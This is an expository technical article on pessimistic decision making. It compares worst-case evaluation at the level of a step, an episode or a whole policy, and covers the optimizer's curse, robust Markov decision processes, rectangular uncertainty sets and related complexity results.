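# Pessimism per Step, per Episode or per Policy in Safe Decision Making

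## What pessimism is, and three levels at which to apply it

In decision theory and machine learning, pessimism means choosing actions by a low estimate of their value instead of the best estimate. The low estimate may be the value in the worst case the decision maker still considers possible, the lower end of a confidence interval, or the best estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty. Researchers use pessimism when an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) has an unreliable model of its surroundings, too little data, or a goal its designers may have specified incorrectly.

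For a single decision, a pessimistic agent finds the worst case for each option and takes the option whose worst case is best. Most agents make many decisions in a row, so someone must also decide how often the worst case may change. The agent can work out the worst case separately at every step, once per episode, or once for its whole policy. These three levels of pessimism can lead to different behaviour even when the agent's uncertainty is the same.

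### Why the best-looking option disappoints

If a firm estimates the value of several investments and buys the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. This is because an investment is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it can be substantial. When all the options are truly worth zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 on average with three options and by about 2 with thirty, according to textbook figures reproduced in the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

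The general reason is Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies it to costs, which are minimized rather than maximized, so the decision with the lowest estimated cost will on average cost more than its estimate.

Better statistics do not always prevent false gains. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no placement rule could beat random assignment. They then followed the common procedure of fitting a model to past outcomes, choosing the placements it rates highest, and using model predictions to measure the improvement. The estimated employment gains were around 60%. Such false gains can persist even when the model is accurate on new data, past assignments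 were random, and a second model trained on separate data does the evaluation. One cause is regularisation, which pulls a model's predictions toward zero where data are sparse. This introduces errors, and an optimiser will select options that look better because of them.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the winner's curse, in which the chosen option's estimate is inflated, from regret, the gap in true value between the best option and the chosen one. Regret is zero whenever the best option is chosen, however inflated its estimate. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, subtracting the same safety margin from each doesn't change their ranking, so pessimism changes the choice only when some estimates are more uncertain than others.

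A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each is labeled with an estimate of how many. The first box is labeled 50, which is exact. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, so by up to 19 either way. They are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but each of the nine boxes actually holds 45 coins. Someone who picks the highest estimate takes the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins. A pessimist subtracts 19 from each of the nine inexact labels to get the fewest coins each box could hold. The highest result is 41, so the pessimist takes the box with 50.

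*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a bound in which overestimates and underestimates have different effects. Let f be an option's true value and g the agent's estimate of it. Let b be the best option and c the option with the highest estimate. The regret from choosing c, f(b) − f(c), is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the largest overestimate, g(x) − f(x), over all options x. The second is small as long as at least one good option is not badly underrated. A single badly overrated option can therefore ruin the choice, and an agent with more options has more chances to find one. Underestimates matter only if every good option is badly underrated, because an underrated option just goes unchosen.

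Suppose now that the agent is pessimistic enough that g never exceeds f. Then

f(c) ≥ g(c) ≥ g(b),

where the first step holds because g is low and the second because c has the highest estimate. It follows that f(b) − f(c) ≤ f(b) − g(b). The pessimist loses at most the amount by which it underrated the best option, and its errors about everything else drop out. This is the basic argument for pessimism. It also gives a reason not to be more pessimistic than necessary, since the bound on the loss grows as g(b) sinks.

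Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment as an alternative to pessimism. This method uses Bayes' rule to combine a prior distribution over the true values with the estimates, then ranks the options by the result. It lowers high and unreliable estimates, much as pessimism does, but it needs a prior that somebody believes. Pessimism needs only a list of possibilities or a limit on the errors, but it ignores how likely the bad case is.

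### Decisions in sequence

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the usual definition. In each state, the agent picks an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state, and each step brings a numerical reward. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, which may depend on the whole history and may involve chance. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that occurred. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Because trajectories depend on chance, people normally judge a policy by its expected return.

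The state-action frequency μ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. It is the sum, over all steps t, of γ^t times the probability of being in s and taking a at step t. If r(s, a) is the average reward for that state and action, the expected return equals the sum of μ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions. Two policies with the same frequencies therefore have the same expected return, whatever the rewards are.

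An agent that is unsure of its model or its goal has an uncertainty set, which contains the transition models or reward functions it treats as possible. Each member of the set is called a hypothesis. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rest of this section assumes that the transitions are known and the rewards are uncertain. It also assumes that the agent does not see the rewards while it acts, so it cannot learn from them which hypothesis is true.

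### Three moments for choosing the worst case

We can picture pessimism as an opponent who picks the hypothesis and wants the agent to do badly. The three levels differ in when the opponent has to pick.

Under per-step pessimism the opponent picks anew at every step, after seeing the state and the action. Each step counts at the lowest reward that any hypothesis gives it, and the policy's score is the expected sum of those lowest rewards, E[Σ min r]. Under per-episode pessimism the opponent waits until the run is over, looks at the trajectory, and picks one hypothesis for all of it. The score is E[min Σ r], the average over trajectories of the lowest total. Under per-policy pessimism the opponent reads the policy and commits to one hypothesis before anything happens, so that chance takes its course afterwards. The score is min E[Σ r], the lowest expected return. For any policy and any one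 set of hypotheses,

E[Σ min r] ≤ E[min Σ r] ≤ min E[Σ r].

The proof uses only the definition of a minimum. For any trajectory and any hypothesis h, the lowest reward in the set at each step is at most the reward under h, so the sum of the lowest rewards is at most the total under h. This holds for every h, including the one with the lowest total for that trajectory, so averaging over trajectories puts the per-step score at or below the per-episode score. Similarly, the lowest total on each trajectory is at most the total under any fixed h, so the average of the lowest totals is at most the expected return under h. This includes the h with the lowest expected return, so the per-episode score is at or below the per-policy score. The proof also holds with discounting, which only multiplies rewards by positive numbers. The second inequality, that the average of a minimum is at most the minimum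 of the averages, is the inequality behind the optimizer's curse with minima in place of maxima.

All three scores coincide when one hypothesis is worst for every state and action the policy can reach. Weaker conditions are enough for two of the scores to agree. The step and episode scores agree if, within each trajectory, one hypothesis is worst at every step, even if that hypothesis differs between trajectories. The episode and policy scores agree if the same hypothesis gives the lowest total on every trajectory. This is always true when the policy and environment are both deterministic, because then there is only one trajectory.

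The per-policy score is the minimum, over hypotheses, of the sum of μ(s, a) · r(s, a), where μ(s, a) is the state-action frequency. For the per-step score, the opponent can switch hypotheses at every step, so the minimum moves inside the sum and each state and action gets its own worst reward. Per-step pessimism is therefore per-policy pessimism with a larger set, one that also contains every reward function made by choosing, for each state and action, the reward from any one of the original hypotheses. A set that already contains all these combinations is called rectangular, a property that matters a great deal once the transitions are uncertain. The frequencies do not determine the per-episode score, because it depends on which actions occur together in the same run.

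### A worked example

An agent acts twice, choosing A, B or C each time. The rewards depend on which of two hypotheses is true. Action A gives a reward of 3 under hypothesis 1 and −1 under hypothesis 2, action B gives the reverse, and action C gives 0.5 under both. The table lists the scores of five plans.

| Plan | Total under hypothesis 1 | Total under hypothesis 2 | Per step | Per episode | Per policy |
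|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 6 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| AB | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| CC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One coin toss decides between AA and BB | 6 or −2, average 2 | −2 or 6, average 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| A new toss before each step decides between A and B | 6, 2 or −2, average 2 | 6, 2 or −2, average 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Plan AB pays 2 whichever hypothesis is true. An agent using per-step pessimism nevertheless scores it −2, because it evaluates A under hypothesis 2 and B under hypothesis 1, even though no single hypothesis makes both bad. The agent therefore picks CC and gives up a sure 2 for a sure 1. At the other two levels, AB scores 2 and beats CC.

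The coin toss between AA and BB scores differently under per-episode and per-policy pessimism. Once the coin has landed, the agent is committed to AA or BB, and each has a hypothesis under which it yields −2. The per-episode opponent sees the coin and picks that hypothesis, so the plan scores −2. The per-policy opponent has to pick before the toss. Whichever hypothesis it picks, the agent has an even chance of 6 or −2, which averages 2. The agent accepts the toss only under per-policy pessimism, which ranks it equal to AB.

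If the agent tosses a coin before each step, the two tosses match half the time, and it plays AA or BB. Otherwise it plays AB or BA. The per-episode score is then the average of −2 and 2, which is 0, so all three levels give different scores. Both coin plans choose A with probability one half at each step, so they have the same per-step and per-policy scores.

### Who gets to see the coin

AB achieves the same 2 without the toss, but in some other problems only a random policy achieves the best worst case. Grand-Clément describes a problem with one state and two actions, where one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the agent does not know which is which. If the agent sticks to either action, its worst case is zero. If it tosses a fair coin at each step, it can expect half of the maximum whichever action is the good one, and no policy has a better worst case. Delage, Kuhn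 and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, found a more general result. For any measure of risk that is averse to unknown probabilities and meets a mild continuity condition, they can construct a problem in which a random decision is strictly better than every deterministic one.

Economists have argued over this hedge since Howard Raiffa proposed it in 1961. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested it with two urns. One holds 49 white and 51 red balls. The other holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportion. A bet on white wins with probability 49%. Raiffa's alternative is to toss a coin to choose between green and yellow, which wins with probability 50% whichever ball is drawn. Once the coin has landed, however, the player holds a bet on a single colour, and the chance of drawing that colour is unknown.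 Per-policy pessimism considers each possible ball and averages over the coin toss, while per-episode pessimism considers each result of the toss separately.

Both descriptions are accurate, and the experimenters showed them to participants in short videos. When offered the coin bet, 14 of 54 people took it after the instructions alone, 32 of 48 after the ball-by-ball video and 18 of 44 after the coin-by-coin video. The groups are small, but the ball-by-ball argument evidently persuaded many people who had not thought of it themselves.

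Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, attribute the difference to timing. A coin toss after the unknown state of the world is settled evens out the payoffs across states, so it acts as a hedge. If the toss comes first, the decision maker ends up holding one of the original bets and is just as exposed as before. For example, someone who doesn't know the weather in Athens or Beijing and tosses a coin to choose between bets on the two cities' temperatures still holds a bet with unknown odds.

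For an artificial agent, choosing a level is largely a factual question of whether the source of the bad case can react to the coin. A reward function that is unknown but already fixed cannot, so the per-policy score is the right lower bound on expected return, and using the lower scores gives up value. An opponent who watches the agent can react, which makes the per-policy score too optimistic. Neither fact settles how to treat a single high-stakes run, in which the coin plan returns −2 half the time under either hypothesis. Per-episode pessimism rejects that gamble, but it doesn't protect against bad luck in general. If the set contains only one hypothesis, all three scores reduce to the ordinary expected return, and known risks carry no penalty at any level.

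### Overcaution, exploitability and guarantees

Three measures will serve to compare the levels from here on.

Overcaution is the value that an agent gives up to guard against combinations of errors that cannot occur. In the example it is 1, the difference between the guaranteed 2 from AB and the guaranteed 1 from CC. Pessimism has another drawback, which can arise at any level. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) reports a finding by Iancu and Trichakis that a plan chosen only for its worst case may perform worse than it needs to when the worst case does not happen. Their remedy is to choose, among the plans with the best worst-case value, one that does well in a typical case.

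Whether a choice is overcautious depends on whether the agent's set of hypotheses includes the true one. Suppose the true hypothesis is a third one that the agent overlooked, under which A and B each yield −1 and C still yields 0.5. Then AB yields −2 and CC yields 1. The per-step agent is still safe, because the third hypothesis happens to combine A's payoff from one of the hypotheses it considered with B's payoff from the other.

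Exploitability is the extent to which an exploiter can profit from a rule's gaps. There are three kinds of exploiter. One is an optimiser, including the agent's own planning procedure, that searches for options whose supposedly low estimate is still too high. The overlooked hypothesis leaves such a gap, and AB falls within it.

A pessimistic rule may also face an adversary who sees more than the rule allows for. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (Pokutta and Xu, 2021) calls an adversary anticipatory if it has access to the learner's current random choice, and shows that a published method for finding decisions that hold up in every scenario overlooks this kind of adversary. In that method, one algorithm uses random noise to propose scenarios, and a second answers each scenario with the decision that suits it best. The first algorithm's guarantee is valid only against opponents who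 cannot see the current noise, but the second algorithm answers after seeing the scenario that the noise helped produce. In a small counterexample, the published theorem implies that the method's final decision scores close to 1 in every scenario, but its actual worst-case score is at most −1/5, even though a decision with a worst-case score of 0 was available.

The third kind of exploiter is the agent itself at a later step. Suppose it adopts AB for its score of 2, plays A, and then considers only the second step. B might give −1 and C gives 0.5 for certain, so it switches to C. The sequence AC gives −0.5 under hypothesis 2, which is worse than the worst case of either AB or CC. The plan was not time-consistent, because it was best at the start but no longer looked best at the second step. Tossing a coin has the same weakness. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that a player who reconsiders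 after the toss will want to toss again, and again after that, and may end up betting on white after all. In the two-step example, the per-step agent never changes its mind, since C looks best at both steps.

A score's guarantee is what we can conclude from it about the true return, and under what conditions. If the true reward function is in the set, all three scores are lower bounds on the expected return. The per-policy score is the highest and so the most informative, but it assumes that the same hypothesis holds regardless of chance events. The per-episode score remains valid if a different hypothesis holds in each run, even if an opponent chooses it after seeing the whole run. The per-step score remains valid even if the hypothesis changes during a run.

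The ordering of the scores applies when the levels use the same set of hypotheses, but real methods seldom share one. An agent that considers only hypothesis 1 gives AA a per-step score of 6, while an agent that considers both hypotheses gives it a per-policy score of −2. Per-step pessimism, supposedly the most cautious level, is the reckless one here because its set is too small. How a method builds its set can matter more than the level at which it takes the minimum. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suspected this in *Inverse Reward Design* after finding that a per-step minimum over a random sample of reward functions was more robust than a minimum over whole trajectories.

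## Uncertain dynamics: whether the worst case may change at every step

The choice of set matters even more when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because the set's shape can determine whether the worst case may change from step to step. Consider a job with two stages. The first succeeds with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and the planner knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected number of successes is p + (1 − p) = 1 for any p. A planner who finds the worst case separately for each stage uses p = 0.4 for the first and p = 0.6 for the second. Each stage then succeeds with probability 0.4, for an expected total of 0.8. If another job guaranteed an expected total of 0.9, this planner would choose it and lose 0.1 to guard against an impossible case, in which p is both 0.4 and 0.6.

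In a robust MDP, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities P lie in an uncertainty set 𝒫. Let R(π, P) be the expected discounted return of policy π under P. The agent looks for the policy that solves

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} R(π, P).

People usually build 𝒫 from data, for example by including every P within some distance of the observed frequencies. Grand-Clément points out that if 𝒫 contains the true P with, say, 95% probability, then with at least that probability the policy's true expected return is no lower than the calculated worst case.

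As written, the formula expresses per-policy pessimism because it uses a single P for the whole policy. For some sets, though, the answer is the same as if the opponent could change P at every step.

### Rectangular and non-rectangular sets

A set 𝒫 is s-rectangular if the opponent can choose the transition probabilities out of each state independently of its choices for other states, so that 𝒫 is the Cartesian product of sets 𝒫_s, one per state. It is sa-rectangular if the opponent can also choose independently for each action, so that 𝒫 is a product of sets 𝒫_sa, one per state-action pair. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. A set that is not s-rectangular is called non-rectangular.

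A set of models is s-rectangular if, for any two models in it, the set also contains every model that uses one's probabilities for some states and the other's for the rest. The two-stage job's set is not s-rectangular, because the mixture with p = 0.4 at stage one and p = 0.6 at stage two is not a possible model. On a graph with one stage's chance of success on each axis, the possible models form a diagonal line from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.4). The smallest s-rectangular set that contains this line is the square around it, and the planner's 0.8 comes from the corner (0.4, 0.4).

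An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets differ. An agent in a start state chooses between two actions. Each leads either to a good state, with a reward of 1, or to a bad state, with a reward of 0, and the agent then returns to the start. Action 1 reaches the good state with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. This set of models is s-rectangular because p affects the transitions from only one state. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. But the smallest sa-rectangular set containing these models also includes one in which both actions always lead to the bad state, so no policy has a worst-case reward above zero.

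The two cases again differ in whether the opponent sees the result of the agent's coin flip. With an sa-rectangular set it in effect does, so the agent always has a deterministic best policy. The opponent does not see the result when the set is only s-rectangular, and the best policy may then have to be randomized.

### Why independence allows backward calculation

In an ordinary MDP, the agent can calculate the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. Write

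b_P(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′)]

for the expected reward of action a in state s plus the discounted value of the next state s′. The Bellman equation then gives the value of a state as v(s) = max_a b_P(s, a). In a problem with a last step, the agent starts there and works backward, which is known as dynamic programming. In an endless problem it starts from any guess and applies the equation over and over, and each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ.

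The robust versions insert a minimum. For an sa-rectangular set the equation is

v(s) = max_a min_{P ∈ 𝒫} b_P(s, a),

and for an s-rectangular set it is

v(s) = max_{π(s)} min_{P ∈ 𝒫} Σ_a π(s, a) · b_P(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

Grand-Clément explains why this works from the opponent's side. Once the policy is fixed, the opponent faces its own MDP, in which its "actions" in state s are the members of 𝒫_s and its reward is the agent's loss. Backward calculation solves an ordinary MDP because the decision maker's choice of action in one state does not limit its choices in other states. Rectangularity gives the opponent the same freedom, so the minima found state by state together form one model in the set. In the two-stage job, the calculation gives p = 0.6 at stage two and p = 0.4 at stage one, but no possible model has both.

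For sa-rectangular sets, and for s-rectangular sets that are convex (they contain every average of their members), Grand-Clément proves that the agent's best worst-case return is the same whether P stays fixed or the opponent picks it afresh at every step. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, report a similar result for long-run average reward in the sa-rectangular case. Against a policy without memory, a fixed model can push the return arbitrarily close to the lowest level that an opponent who sees every action and remembers everything could force. Adopting one of these rectangular sets therefore means adopting per-step pessimism, even though the formula at the top describes a single choice of P.

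For some rectangular sets, the minimum reduces to a simple penalty. Suppose that for each state and action, the absolute differences between the true and estimated next-state probabilities sum to at most β. The opponent's best move is to shift probability β/2 from the best next state to the worst. If the reward does not depend on the next state, this lowers the action's value by γβ/2 times the gap between those two states' values. The agent can therefore plan with the estimated model and subtract this amount at every step. In the two-stage job, shifting 0.1 of probability from success to failure lowers the value by 0.1 per stage, and the two penalties account for the whole difference between 1.0 and 0.8. Penalties on separate steps can only add up, even where a real error would lower the return at one step and raise it at another.

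Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use this shortcut in policy-gradient training, which improves a policy through many small changes to its action probabilities. With S states and A actions, one robust update takes on the order of S² · A · log(1/ε) operations for accuracy ε, the same as an ordinary update. General convex optimization needs S⁴ · A · log(1/ε) for sa-rectangular sets, which is 10,000 times more when there are 100 states. However, the simplified sets ignore the rule that probabilities cannot be negative. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such sets may include "absurd models" and make policies more conservative than necessary.

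### What goes wrong in general sets

Without rectangularity, computing the worst-case performance of even a single given policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in general in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Grand-Clément's proof starts from a famous problem in the class, which asks whether a round trip through a network can visit every node exactly once. Each of the n nodes becomes a state, and the agent has no choices and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is at the starting node. The opponent sets the transition probabilities along the network's links to keep the agent away from the start for as long as possible. An extra rule ties the states together by requiring the probabilities leading into each state to add up to 1, just as those leading out of it do. The agent therefore gets back to the start in n steps or fewer on average. Its total discounted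 reward can fall as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if it comes back after exactly n steps every time, and the opponent can arrange this only if the round trip exists. A fast way to calculate the worst case would therefore also answer the network question quickly. Without the extra rule, the set is rectangular and the calculation is easy.

Finding a good policy is no easier. Grand-Clément reports that finding the best policy against the worse of just two known transition models is NP-hard.

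The best policy may also need memory. Suppose the agent that wants to reach the good state now faces a p that is either exactly 0 or exactly 1. Without memory, it can do no better than choose between the two actions by coin toss at every step, which with γ = 0.9 has a worst-case return of about 2.4. With memory, it can toss the coin once, then keep repeating that action if it reached the good state and switch to the other if it didn't. This raises the worst-case return to about 4.3, out of a possible 4.7. The set in this example is s-rectangular but not convex. If it also contained the values between 0 and 1, memory would not help, because at p = 0.5 the two actions are equally good and there is nothing to learn. Grand-Clément gives examples of convex, non-rectangular sets where memory does help.

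These difficulties led researchers to look for other kinds of set that still allow backward calculation. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are fully compatible with backward calculation, meaning that it gives the right worst case for every choice of rewards. Their proof relies on a property they call simultaneous solvability, which requires that, for any payoffs attached to the transitions, a single model in the set is the worst at every state.

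It is not hard to see why rectangularity comes out as the answer. The Bellman equation takes its minimum at one state at a time, so the result depends only on which probabilities the set permits at each state considered alone. Two sets that agree on this get the same result, even if one of them rules out combinations that the other allows. Backward calculation therefore always solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set around the one supplied, and in the two-stage job it returns 0.8 for the line and the square alike. (Strictly, the theorem applies once the set has been made convex. Grand-Clément shows that the four corners of a square together with its centre are not a rectangular set, yet they cause no trouble, because the centre is never uniquely the worst point.)

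### Sets with shared factors

The best-known attempt at a compromise is the r-rectangular set. Despite the name, it is usually not rectangular in either of the senses above. It assumes that a small number r of underlying factors generate all the transition probabilities:

P(s, a, s′) = Σ_i u_sa(i) · w_i(s′).

Each factor w_i is a probability distribution over next states, which the opponent picks from a set 𝒲_i specific to that factor. The weights u_sa(i) are known and add up to 1. In a medical model, for example, one factor might describe how patients fare when a treatment works and another how they fare when it doesn't, and the weights would be the known proportions of these two cases for each condition and treatment. Since many states share the same factors, the opponent cannot change the probabilities in one state without changing them in others. This restriction was supposed to prevent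 the overcaution that rectangular sets cause.

Grand-Clément and colleagues show that it doesn't when the reward depends only on the current state and action, which is the case where backward calculation works for these sets. The equation for b then becomes

b_P(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ_i u_sa(i) · [Σ_s′ w_i(s′) · v(s′)].

The opponent does the most harm by making each term in square brackets as small as possible. Those terms don't depend on the state or action, and the weights are never negative, so the same choice of factors is worst for every state and action. Having to share the factors therefore does not weaken the opponent, and every policy without memory has the same worst-case return over the r-rectangular set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it.

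Sharing can limit the opponent when the reward depends on the next state, because a shift in probability may hurt the agent at one stage and help it at another, as in the two-stage job. In an ordinary MDP, replacing each reward with its average over the next states removes this dependence. In a robust MDP, that average depends on the unknown probabilities, so the replacement changes the problem. With rewards of this kind, Grand-Clément shows that evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor, and that the best policy may need memory.

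So r-rectangular sets are either as cautious as rectangular ones or as hard to solve as general ones, and Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that the practical case for them is weak. Still, one reason to use factors is that estimating a few of them pools data from many states, which may produce a smaller set. Any reduction in overcaution then comes from the better estimates.

### The case for non-rectangular sets

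In the two-stage job, the set is non-rectangular because one unknown quantity affects both stages. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, give a more general reason to use such sets. With plenty of data, the smallest confidence sets for transition probabilities are ellipsoids around the best estimate, which are not rectangular.

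This is true even if the errors in different states are independent. Suppose that a policy's return depends on the sum of ten unknown quantities, each estimated independently with a normally distributed error and a standard error of 1. A box that contains all ten true values with 95% probability has to extend about 2.8 to either side of each estimate. At its worst corner, all ten errors are as harmful as the box allows, and the estimated sum is 28 too high. A sphere around the estimates with the same 95% coverage has a radius of about 4.3, and at its worst point the estimated sum is only 13.5 too high. The sphere leaves out the corners because ten independent errors are very unlikely to all be large and harmful at once. A planner who uses the box therefore has to prepare for about twice the loss, even though both sets have the same statistical guarantee.

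Li and colleagues offer three algorithms for sets like these. Two of them evaluate a given policy. The more exact one searches the set for the model under which the policy performs worst, adding random noise to avoid getting stuck at a model that is only locally the worst. It finds the true worst case, but slowly. The other is quicker and uses no randomness, but it finds only an approximate worst case, and the bound on its error grows with a measure of how far the set is from being rectangular. The third algorithm, an actor-critic method, also improves the policy by combining worst-case evaluation with gradual changes to the policy. It comes within ε of the best worst-case value after on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations.

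The problem previously had no such guarantee, but this one can require a lot of computation. Ten times the accuracy may take 10,000 times as many iterations, whereas for well-behaved rectangular sets the computation grows only with powers of log(1/ε). The NP-hardness result implies that no algorithm can match that slower growth for general sets unless P = NP. Li and colleagues also consider only policies without memory, so their "best" policy is the best among those, and an agent that remembers what it has seen might do better.

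When such methods are too slow, a planner can instead use the smallest rectangular set that contains the efficient one. This still gives a valid lower bound on the worst case. How loose the bound is depends on the problem, and the example with ten estimates suggests that it gets looser as the number of separate uncertainties grows.

### Limiting the number of bad steps

Another way to restrain the opponent is to let the worst case change at every step but limit how often it can be bad. Grand-Clément describes one such model, called Lightning Does Not Strike Twice. Each state has its usual transition probabilities and a set of worse ones, and the opponent may use the worse ones at most k times in a run.

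Suppose each of ten stages succeeds with probability 0.5 normally and 0.4 under bad conditions. If every stage can have bad conditions, the worst case is 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 expected successes. If at most k = 3 stages can, it is 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.7. Setting k to 0 gives the ordinary forecast of 5.0, and setting it to 10 gives full per-step pessimism.

Backward calculation works here once the state includes the number of bad steps the opponent has left. Let v(s, j) be the value of state s with j bad steps remaining. For each action, the agent takes the lower of two numbers. One is the expected reward plus the discounted future value under the usual probabilities, with j unchanged. The other is the same quantity under the worst available probabilities, with j reduced by one. The agent then picks the action whose lower number is highest. When j reaches 0, the problem is an ordinary MDP. The method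 multiplies the number of states by k + 1, which adds only modest computation compared with solving an NP-hard problem.

The resulting policy becomes less cautious as the opponent uses up its bad steps. To follow it, the agent must know how many bad steps have occurred, and Grand-Clément questions whether it could. The agent sees which state came next, but it usually cannot tell whether that was an unlucky outcome under the usual probabilities or an ordinary outcome under worse ones. For example, a single failure is very weak evidence about whether the chance of success was 0.5 or 0.4.

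The limit also needs justification. If each of the ten stages has an independent 10% chance of being bad, more than three will be bad only about 1.3% of the time, so a limit of three is reasonable. If a common cause such as a power cut can spoil all ten stages together, the figure of 4.7 is falsely reassuring. The limit is also unjustified against an intelligent adversary that can cause a fourth bad stage, since it has no reason to stop at three.

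### How long a bad case lasts

The right kind of set depends largely on how long the true probabilities stay the same. The per-episode opponent could choose uncertain rewards after a run was over, but it has to choose transition probabilities when the episode begins because they help produce the run.

The agent with the good and bad states shows how much this matters. Suppose p is either 0 or 1, and the agent makes 50 choices, five in each of ten episodes, and can remember earlier episodes. The table lists the highest expected number of visits to the good state, without discounting, that the agent can guarantee.

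| When p can change | Guaranteed expected visits to the good state |
|---|---|
| Never | 49.5 |
| At the start of each episode | 45 |
| Before each choice | 25 |
| After each choice, once the opponent has seen the action | 0 |

If p never changes, the agent has to guess only once. If p can change between episodes, the agent has to guess once per episode and loses half a visit each time. If p can change before every choice, past experience doesn't help, and the agent can only keep choosing at random. An opponent that reacts to the action itself can always send the agent to the bad state. Assuming too much change therefore lowers the estimate and also removes the agent's reason to learn. An agent that forgets everything between episodes is limited to 45 even if p never changes, so whether the bad case lasts forever or for one episode matters only to an agent that remembers what it learned in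 earlier episodes.

Assuming that the dynamics are fixed when they can change may be just as serious a mistake. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent with no choices is in one of two states and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One model always sends it to state A, another always sends it to state B, and any fixed mixture of the two is possible. With γ = 0.9, the agent's return is at least about 5 under every fixed mixture. But an opponent that alternates between the models can make the agent move at every step, which reduces the return to 0. The per-policy guarantee of 5 therefore holds only if the mixture stays fixed. A rectangular set would have given 0 as the worst case.

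Some quantities are fixed or change slowly enough to be treated as fixed, such as the friction in a machine's joints or the average rate at which a disease progresses. Grand-Clément and colleagues mention an application that compares two guidelines for colorectal cancer screening by their worst-case cost. The disease doesn't react to the guideline, so it makes sense to assume one unknown model for the whole comparison. Other quantities stay the same within an episode but differ between episodes, such as a patient's response to a drug during one course of treatment or the weight of the cargo on one delivery. The clearest cases for per-step pessimism involve someone who watches and responds, such as a competitor who sets prices or an attacker inside a computer network.

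The fact that probabilities change at every step does not by itself justify assuming the worst at every step. Grand-Clément shows that if the probabilities vary randomly and independently from one step to the next, the expected return depends only on their average at each step. If p in the two-stage job varied in this way with an average of 0.5, the expected number of successes would still be 1. A drone's flight in gusty wind can therefore be planned using the average effect of the gusts if that average is known, at least when the goal is to maximize expected return. If it is unknown, the uncertainty is about the average, which may well stay the same for the whole flight.

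Many systems contain all of these at once. The drone's motors have a fixed efficiency, its cargo has one weight per flight, and another aircraft nearby may react to each of the drone's moves. A single rectangular set would treat the efficiency and the weight as if they could also take new worst-case values at each step. A model could instead hold each unknown quantity fixed for as long as it really is fixed and let only the other aircraft's behavior change from step to step. This would be less cautious but harder to compute.

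## Fixing the worst case in advance or reassessing it along the way

An agent that treats an unknown quantity as fixed can still abandon its plan partway through if it reassesses the worst case whenever it learns something. The value that is worst for the whole plan may not be worst for the part that remains. In the two-step example with actions A, B and C, this led the agent to adopt the plan AB, play A and then switch to C. New information about the world can cause the same kind of reversal before the agent has gained or lost anything.

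Economists have studied such reversals in a model called maxmin expected utility. The agent has a set 𝒞 of probability distributions, known as priors, that it considers possible. It calculates an option's expected utility under each prior and ranks the options by the lowest result:

V(f) = min_{P ∈ 𝒞} E_P[u(f)].

Abraham Wald brought this rule into statistics, and Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from axioms about choice in 1989. Applying it once to a whole plan is per-policy pessimism. When new information arrives, the usual procedure is to update every prior by Bayes' rule and take the minimum expected utility again over the updated set.

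### A bet that reverses

In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, someone draws one ball from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion, but a bet on "red or yellow" wins with probability only 1/3 if no balls are yellow. A pessimistic agent therefore prefers "black or yellow".

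Before showing the ball, the person who drew it announces whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. Otherwise, one bet wins only if the ball is black and the other only if it is red. The bet on black has a worst-case chance of 0, because if all 60 unknown balls are yellow, a ball that isn't yellow must be red. The bet on red has a worst-case chance of 1/3, if all 60 are black, so the agent now prefers red. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) work through this example with climate policies as the bets and low, medium and high climate sensitivity as the colors.

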